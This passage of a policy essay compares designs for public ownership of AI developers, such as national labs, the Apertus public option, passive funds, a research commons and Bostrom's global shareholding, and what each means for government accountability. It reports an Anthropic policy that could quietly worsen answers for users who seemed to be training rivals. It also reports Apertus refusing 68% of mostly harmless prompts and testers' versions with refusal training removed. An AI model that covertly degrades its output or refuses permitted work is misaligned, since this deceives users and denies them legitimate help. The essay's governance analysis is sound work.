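Non-domination fares worst because in nearly every case an official gained, or revealed, a power that the people affected could not easily challenge. The action against Anthropic is the hardest to judge. Anthropic's limits gave Americans some protection against surveillance, but on Pettit's view it was weak because the company could drop them whenever it chose. Judge Lin's ruling does more for citizens because it also protects anyone else the government punishes for criticising it.

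### The case for more control

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from everyone's books, songs, journalism and code, so everyone deserves a share of the profits and a role in deciding the technology's future. Public ownership alone does not guarantee that role. The public owns nearly a tenth of Intel but has no say in what the company does, because the Commerce Department holds the shares and has promised to vote with the board. Sanders would give the public real votes, so it would be crucial who casts them.

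Suppose that his fund had held half of Anthropic in February 2026 and that the president had controlled the fund. The government could have pressed for "all lawful uses" through the company's board, and would have needed only a little support from other shareholders to succeed. There would have been no ban for a court to overturn, and a company half owned by the government would have been much less likely to sue it. If trustees whom the president could not dismiss had controlled the fund, they might have used its votes to defend the limit on surveillance.

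Ackerman argues for nationalization because he distrusts the people who now run the companies. He cites a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model's release only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. But it is reasonable to ask why a company should draft the rules for its own regulation. He also quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He argues that people outside the companies cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to excite investors.

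Ackerman is right that outsiders know too little. But the government has also kept secrets about AI in 2026, including its test for which models are covered and its evidence against Fable 5. Public ownership does not prevent such secrecy, as the Atomic Energy Commission's record shows. Nationalization would help the public find out what the developers are building only if it came with a duty to publish.

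In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) treat the question as one about democracy, asking whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a handful of companies remake work and public discussion. They note that many democracies hold shares in large companies. A German state government has a stake in Volkswagen, for example, and France has one in Renault. They also criticise Trump for buying stakes with almost no public debate. The Intel negotiations support this criticism, since only 15 days passed between his attack on Tan and the signing. Their argument is therefore mostly about a kind of public shareholding that Washington has not yet tried. The foreign examples show that it can coexist with a free society, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because a government that influences a carmaker does not thereby influence what citizens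 read or who watches them.

### The case against it

Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft", and he rejects both. He argues that officials would decide which companies and designs succeed, and that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. He fears most for free speech, because a government with a stake in an AI company could press it to change what its models tell people. His best evidence is that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and their jokes about Trump.

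Carr did this without owning a station, and neither the actions against Anthropic nor the pressure on Nvidia depended on ownership. Thierer's examples therefore show that this government abuses the powers it has, which is a good reason not to give it more, but they don't show that keeping AI companies private is enough to protect speech. His prediction that government stakes will stifle innovation is untested. Intel's share price has risen fivefold since the deal, but demand for AI chips would have lifted it anyway.

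Huddleston and DeHaven, who write for the Cato Institute, focus on conflicts of interest. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of the government's own shares, and a procurement office might favour a company the government partly owns. They also worry that officials could use a stake to obtain user data they could not otherwise get. Their warning about picking winners too early is persuasive, since a government that invested in the leading internet companies of the late 1990s might have bought shares in Yahoo. They ask how the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have gone if the government had been a large shareholder as well as a customer. That depends on the terms of the stake, since a passive one like the government's in Intel would have given it no new way to remove Anthropic's limits, while voting shares on Sanders's model could have.

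The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* makes the most sweeping objection, that the greatest danger is AI "aligned with political power". It argues that a government that shares in profits will inevitably share in decisions, and that companies are helping to bring this about. OpenAI, for instance, has proposed public wealth funds. The evidence doesn't support "inevitably", since nobody has shown that the Commerce Department has used its Intel shares to direct the company in the 15 months since the deal. U.S. Steel is better evidence for the fear, because the government's special rights let it keep a plant open, but those rights give it control, not profits.

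### Two fears of concentrated power

Ackerman fears that power will concentrate in a handful of tech oligarchs, while Thierer fears that it will concentrate in a small group of regulators and well-connected firms. Events in 2025 and 2026 give each side some support. The White House pressed Intel's board into a deal, and Hegseth tried to punish a company for refusing his terms. Meanwhile, a few executives decided, without any public vote, what the military could do with a technology that may change warfare.

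The two fears also overlap. Ackerman illustrated his article with a photograph of Elon Musk, who controls an AI developer, in the Oval Office. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organization, warning about a "government-empowered oligopoly" as well as a government monopoly. Both writers would worry about large companies that depend on the president's goodwill and a president who can direct them without a statute. The Intel deal is closer to that arrangement than to Ackerman's nationalized industry or Thierer's free market.

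Thierer trusts competition to keep power dispersed, and competition does protect a customer who can change supplier. In the dispute with Anthropic, however, that customer was the Pentagon, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced an agreement to supply it. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater".

Having several AI companies is a poor defence against a government that wants to do something harmful with AI. Suppose five developers can each do the job, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The probability that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the government would almost certainly find a willing supplier. A single private developer would have a 50% chance of refusing, but it would also have great power of its own. If the government owned the only developer, only the developer's staff could refuse.

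If Congress limited surveillance by law, the limit would bind the Pentagon no matter which company it bought from or who owned that company. Huddleston and DeHaven oppose public ownership but want legal safeguards on the government's own use of data and AI. Amodei's complaint that existing surveillance law is out of date points to the same remedy, and Ackerman's and Sanders's cases for public ownership are compatible with it.

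## Which forms of public ownership of AI could keep the government answerable?

A law against mass surveillance restrains officials only if somebody notices when they break it and has the power to stop them. When comparing plans for public ownership, it therefore helps to ask who can give the AI developer orders, who can refuse them, and who can see what the government does with the technology. It also matters whether citizens can switch to another AI service if the public one fails them.

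Money limits most of these plans. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) reports that the four companies' planned capital spending, much of it for AI, is 77% higher than in 2025. A public developer with a tiny fraction of that budget might be accountable and still leave citizens dependent on private companies for the best systems.

### Why owning the machines is not enough

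Governments that buy chips and train national models often call the result "AI sovereignty". Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, argues from a review of 72 sources that a list of national assets does not show who can revise a decision to use a system. In Tran's view, institutions can revise such decisions only if they recognise and keep relevant knowledge, pass it on to one another, protect people who raise serious objections, give somebody the authority to correct mistakes, and keep a workable alternative.

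A hospital could own all its servers and still be unable to change course. For example, a committee might have the power to suspend an AI system, but the hospital might have no safe way to work without it. Or the hospital might be able to switch systems easily, but nobody has to consider complaints. For the United States and China, Tran found much better evidence of resources and official mandates than of complaints that led to a correction, so the review offers a test but doesn't show which country passes it.

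Governments have a good reason to want their own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems. They also explain why Anthropic switched off two of its models for all users in June 2026. The Commerce Department had required a licence before any foreigner could use them, even one living in the United States, and Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

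French-owned AI would protect a French ministry from such an order, but not French citizens from the ministry. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, counts it as an advantage that a state with its own model can decide how the model handles national history and identity. Citizens who disagree with their government about that history have reason to see this as a danger. National ownership can also benefit mainly the suppliers. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) warns that the favoured companies that win the contracts tend to capture national AI programmes.

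### National laboratories and local utilities

In August 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government fully nationalize the leading AI companies, but only if investors turn against them. They would then split each company in two. Public bodies similar to the national laboratories would develop the models under the oversight of Congress. Local or regional utilities would own the data centres and sell computing at regulated prices, much as they sell water or electricity.

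A crash would make the companies cheap to buy, but they would still be expensive to run. The US government spends about $200 billion a year on all research and development, little more than a quarter of what the four technology companies plan to spend. Schneier and Sanders would save money by ending duplicated training runs, giving up the pursuit of AGI, and paying researchers on civil-service scales, letting those who wanted more leave.

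A public laboratory is therefore most likely to fail through slow decline. Lu and colleagues warn that the departure of one lead architect can delay a frontier model by months or years, and Schneier and Sanders themselves say that models lose their value within months. A public laboratory that lost its best people would soon own outdated models, and officials might be tempted to protect it by restricting its competitors.

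Congress would control the laboratories' budgets, but day-to-day orders would probably come from the executive branch. Most of today's national laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, whose head the president appoints. That department classified the Argonne physicists' letter about the hydrogen bomb, so staff who objected to an order might not be allowed to say why. Schneier and Sanders want the models to reflect democratic values, but a president who disliked a model's answers could appoint someone with a different idea of those values.

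Local ownership of the data centres is the more promising half of the plan, because a minister who wanted to cut off a newspaper's access to AI would have to persuade several utilities with different owners. The TVA also sold its power through local utilities, though the Memphis family still needed a court to protect them from their local utility.

### A public option that gives its models away

As long as the companies survive, Sanders and Schneier (2026) prefer a milder plan. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, they recommend a public option, in which publicly run models set a standard that private ones must match to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a family of language models built by two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS).

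*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that publishes its models' weights, training data, code and training methods, along with a charter of the values it trains them to follow. Anyone may download the models, change them and use them commercially. A user who disagrees with a principle in the charter can see what to change and retrain the model. The Swiss government could press the universities to alter the next version, but nobody can recall the copies that people already have. Anthropic's customers had no copies of its models when the Commerce Department acted.

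Apertus already helps some people check on their government. CSCS (2026) reports that the Basel news outlet Bajour has used it to build a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradict their earlier statements. The Canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. People without suitable computers can use the model through a service described in Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). The service set aside computing time on 20 clusters in more than five countries, so a Swiss official could not shut it down by giving an order in Switzerland.

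The project is cheap by the industry's standards. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time to Apertus and related models. Lu and colleagues' figures for two other models imply a price of about $2 an hour, so this time would be worth roughly $20 million, excluding salaries. The four American companies plan to spend about $83 million an hour, or roughly $20 million every 15 minutes.

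Singapore used even less computing power by adapting a 70-billion-weight model from Meta. This took about 76,000 processor hours, while training an Apertus model of that size from scratch took about 6 million. But Singapore cannot inspect everything that went into Meta's model, and it depends on companies continuing to release models it can adapt.

Apertus is also much weaker than the best commercial systems, and CSCS says it is not meant to compete with them. Its larger version has 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Xu and colleagues report that the larger Apertus 1.5 answered 23% of questions correctly and 60% incorrectly on a test of short factual questions. Safety training also made it refuse 68% of a set of prompts that look harmful but are mostly harmless, up from 3%. A newspaper that lost its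 commercial AI service could use Apertus to search documents, but it would notice the drop in quality. A stronger substitute would have to come from a company such as Moonshot, whose government could forbid future releases.

Lu and colleagues point out that commercial models are often replaced within a year, and that a public model without regular upgrades will lose its users. That is the most likely way for a public option to fail, because it puts no pressure on private companies if nobody uses it. More money for upgrades would make the model more capable, but also more dangerous if misused. Xu and colleagues say that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. If a public model became that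 capable, nobody could recall the copies held by criminals, just as nobody could with Kimi K3.

### A passive fund behind a wall

A government that owns shares in an AI company usually also regulates it and buys from it, and these roles conflict. A regulator should be willing to make the company pay for safety, an owner gains when the company avoids that cost, and a customer wants a cheap product that does what officials ask. Suppose a safety rule would cut a company's market value by $40 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $2 billion, and one with the 50% stake that Senator Sanders proposes would lose $20 billion. The accounts of the fund holding the shares would show this loss but not the harm that the rule would prevent. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

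Kalash tries to remove the conflict by separating the government's role as shareholder from its other roles. A public fund, independent of any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI, would hold the shares. Its votes would be capped or suspended, and any board members would be independent trustees with a purely financial role. The government could not use its shares to influence the models' output. It would award its contracts through open tenders with audit trails, and competition authorities and courts would treat the company like any other. Kalash also rules out automatic rescues, so that taxpayers do not become the buyers of last resort.

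Current practice is far from this, as the US government's stake in Intel shows. The Commerce Department votes with Intel's board, much like Kalash's passive owner, but it also paid Intel its subsidies and controls exports of advanced chips.

A passive fund costs the public nothing up front if companies hand over the shares in return for subsidies, computing or contracts, but it brings in fairly little. A 5% stake in each of two companies worth $1 trillion would be worth $100 billion. Spending 4% of that a year would provide $4 billion, or about $12 for each American. That could pay for a good deal of public computing, but it would not replace anyone's wages.

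The fund is designed to give the government a share of the companies' profits but no new power to direct them, so executives remain in charge and citizens get no say in what the companies do. Sanders and Schneier doubt that the government would be impartial even then, because any shareholder wants the share price to rise. They argue that Norway's fund has not steered its oil companies towards greener policies, and that dependence on those companies has held back the government's own climate policy. They would rather tax AI companies on their energy use or output. But a government that relies on such a tax also gains when the companies sell more, so the tax reduces the conflict of interest without ending it.

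Kalash's plan can stop a minister from voting the shares, but legislators would still want the income, and a later legislature could give the fund its votes back. The plan would most likely fail because officials gradually weakened this protection during a crisis, when control of an AI company would be most useful to them.

### A publicly funded research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries less about who owns the leading companies than about who can do research without their permission. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a rival system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested, but he objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

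Konwinski proposes a commons in which researchers from many institutions would share large computing clusters, advanced models and technical staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He accepts that it could not match the budgets of the biggest private laboratories, but hopes that a smaller budget will push its researchers towards ideas those laboratories overlook. This may happen, but researchers cannot study how a frontier model behaves without access to one, so the commons would still need the companies' cooperation.

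The United States already gives researchers computing time through a small public programme, the National AI Research Resource. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) reports a warning from the research groups AI Now and Data & Society that such infrastructure depends on the companies it is supposed to counterbalance. The paper also shows that money for computing is not enough, because open-source software also needs upkeep. Its main example is llama.cpp, a program that lets people run open models on their own machines. The start-up behind it raised money, but not enough to pay for full-time maintenance indefinitely, and another company eventually acquired the start-up. The paper suggests extending a National Science Foundation programme that already pays for the upkeep of open-source software.

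A commons would help the public see what AI models do, because independent scientists could test them and publish the results. Its weak point is the committee that allocates computing time. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* argues that public computing needs rules for allocating it. Without them, officials could block a critic's project by rejecting an application, and they might never have to explain why. Multi-year grants would make this harder, as would letting other scientists make the decisions. But advance funding is not completely secure, since Congress has cancelled money already promised to public broadcasters.

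### Shares for the whole world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership far beyond one country's citizens. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to individuals, pension funds and governments everywhere, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalize them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Some data centres would be abroad, where the host government could not easily seize them.

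This is public ownership only in the sense that much of the public could invest, and in a preamble to a later version Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo". Private investors would provide the money, so it needs no large public budget and can match private spending. The disadvantage for citizens is that their government would give up some ways of taxing or taking over an extremely powerful company.

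Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had equal influence over it, while worldwide share ownership would score perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

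But these figures measure share ownership, and control may be much more concentrated. Bostrom gives the example of share classes with one, ten or 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1% of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else's shares had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He also notes that three asset managers already control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. He compares them to elected representatives, but people without savings can vote for a representative and have no say over an asset manager.

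The plan relies on wealthy and powerful investors to check the government by defending their property. Bostrom expects the company and the government each to be able to block the other, which would make a seizure of power harder. This is an advantage over a national project. But the government would keep its power to regulate, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two models off the market without needing to own shares. The balance would be weakest if there were a single company, because the government might suppress the company's competitors and exempt it from competition law. A company that owed its monopoly to the government would be unlikely to resist it. Bostrom does not choose between one company and several, and says he does not hold strong convictions about the plan as a whole.

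### How the five designs compare

| Design | Who can give orders | Who can refuse | Who can see | Citizens' alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratories and utilities | The president through appointments, Congress through laws and budgets | Staff and local utilities | Congress, and the public if the law requires openness | Any remaining private or open models |
| Open public option | Public funders, but only for future versions | Researchers, and users who keep their own copies | Anyone can see how the model was made | The public model as well as private ones |
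| Passive fund | Company executives | Executives and courts | Shareholders and regulators | The same private services as before |
| Research commons | Whoever allocates computing time | Researchers, who may lose that time | Anyone who reads the published results | Open models, if somebody maintains them |
| Worldwide shareholding | Whoever holds most votes, and the government through regulation | The company and the government can block each other | Shareholders and regulators | Several companies, unless the state backs only one |

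The open public option best protects critics from a government that wants to cut off their access to AI. It protects them much less from a government that uses AI against them, because publishing how a model works does not reveal what a ministry does with its own copy. None of the other designs reliably solves this problem either, so it needs safeguards that do not depend on who owns the developer.

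### Safeguards for any owner

The Pentagon already buys AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for military systems. This keeps it from depending on one company, but it also helps officials get around a refusal like Anthropic's. Having several suppliers protects citizens better if officials need all of them at once. Suppose two developers' systems must both approve any order to cut off a household, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing an unlawful one. An unlawful order then has a 75% chance of being blocked. The United States has long applied the same principle to nuclear weapons by requiring two people to carry out a launch.

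Legislators, judges, journalists and opposition parties also need strong models to check an executive that has them. Governments have done little about this. CSCS offers Apertus to Swiss academics, and America's National AI Research Resource serves scientists, but under Trump's June 2026 order, early access to frontier models goes to the executive branch. A law could require any developer that gives a ministry early access to give the legislature's technical staff the same access.

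Outside testing has a longer record. The Apertus team gave independent testers early access to the model, including versions with the training to refuse harmful requests removed. It kept its detailed test criteria secret because they could help criminals. Tests like these show what a model can do when misused, but not what officials have done with it. To learn that, auditors would need the government's records of its requests, which Anthropic could not see when the Pentagon was using Claude. An inspector who had access to those records and reported to the legislature could find abuses that the people affected knew nothing about.

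Courts are the best-tested safeguard, and they protected both Anthropic and the Memphis family. But they depend on someone who knows about the harm and can afford to sue, and a final ruling can take months. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the action against Anthropic about four weeks after Hegseth announced the boycott, but she did not decide the case until August. Unlike a customer whose service is cut off, a person whom an AI system secretly puts on a watch list may never find out, which is another reason to give auditors the records.

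AI systems that refuse unlawful orders would check the government without waiting for a lawsuit. Claude has refused some government tasks, but a federal appeals court accepted those refusals as a reason for the Pentagon to exclude it. A government that can choose freely will tend to buy the model that refuses least, so the law needs to require every system the state uses to refuse unlawful orders.

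Even then, whoever can retrain a model can remove its refusals, as the Apertus team did for its tests. A ministry can do the same if it owns the developer or runs an open model on its own machines. For a different purpose, Bostrom suggests a technical lock that stops data centres from working unless enough countries keep sending them a coded signal. A similar lock inside one country could require a court and a committee of legislators to agree before anyone changed the state's models. It would only work if ministers could not switch to a model without the lock.
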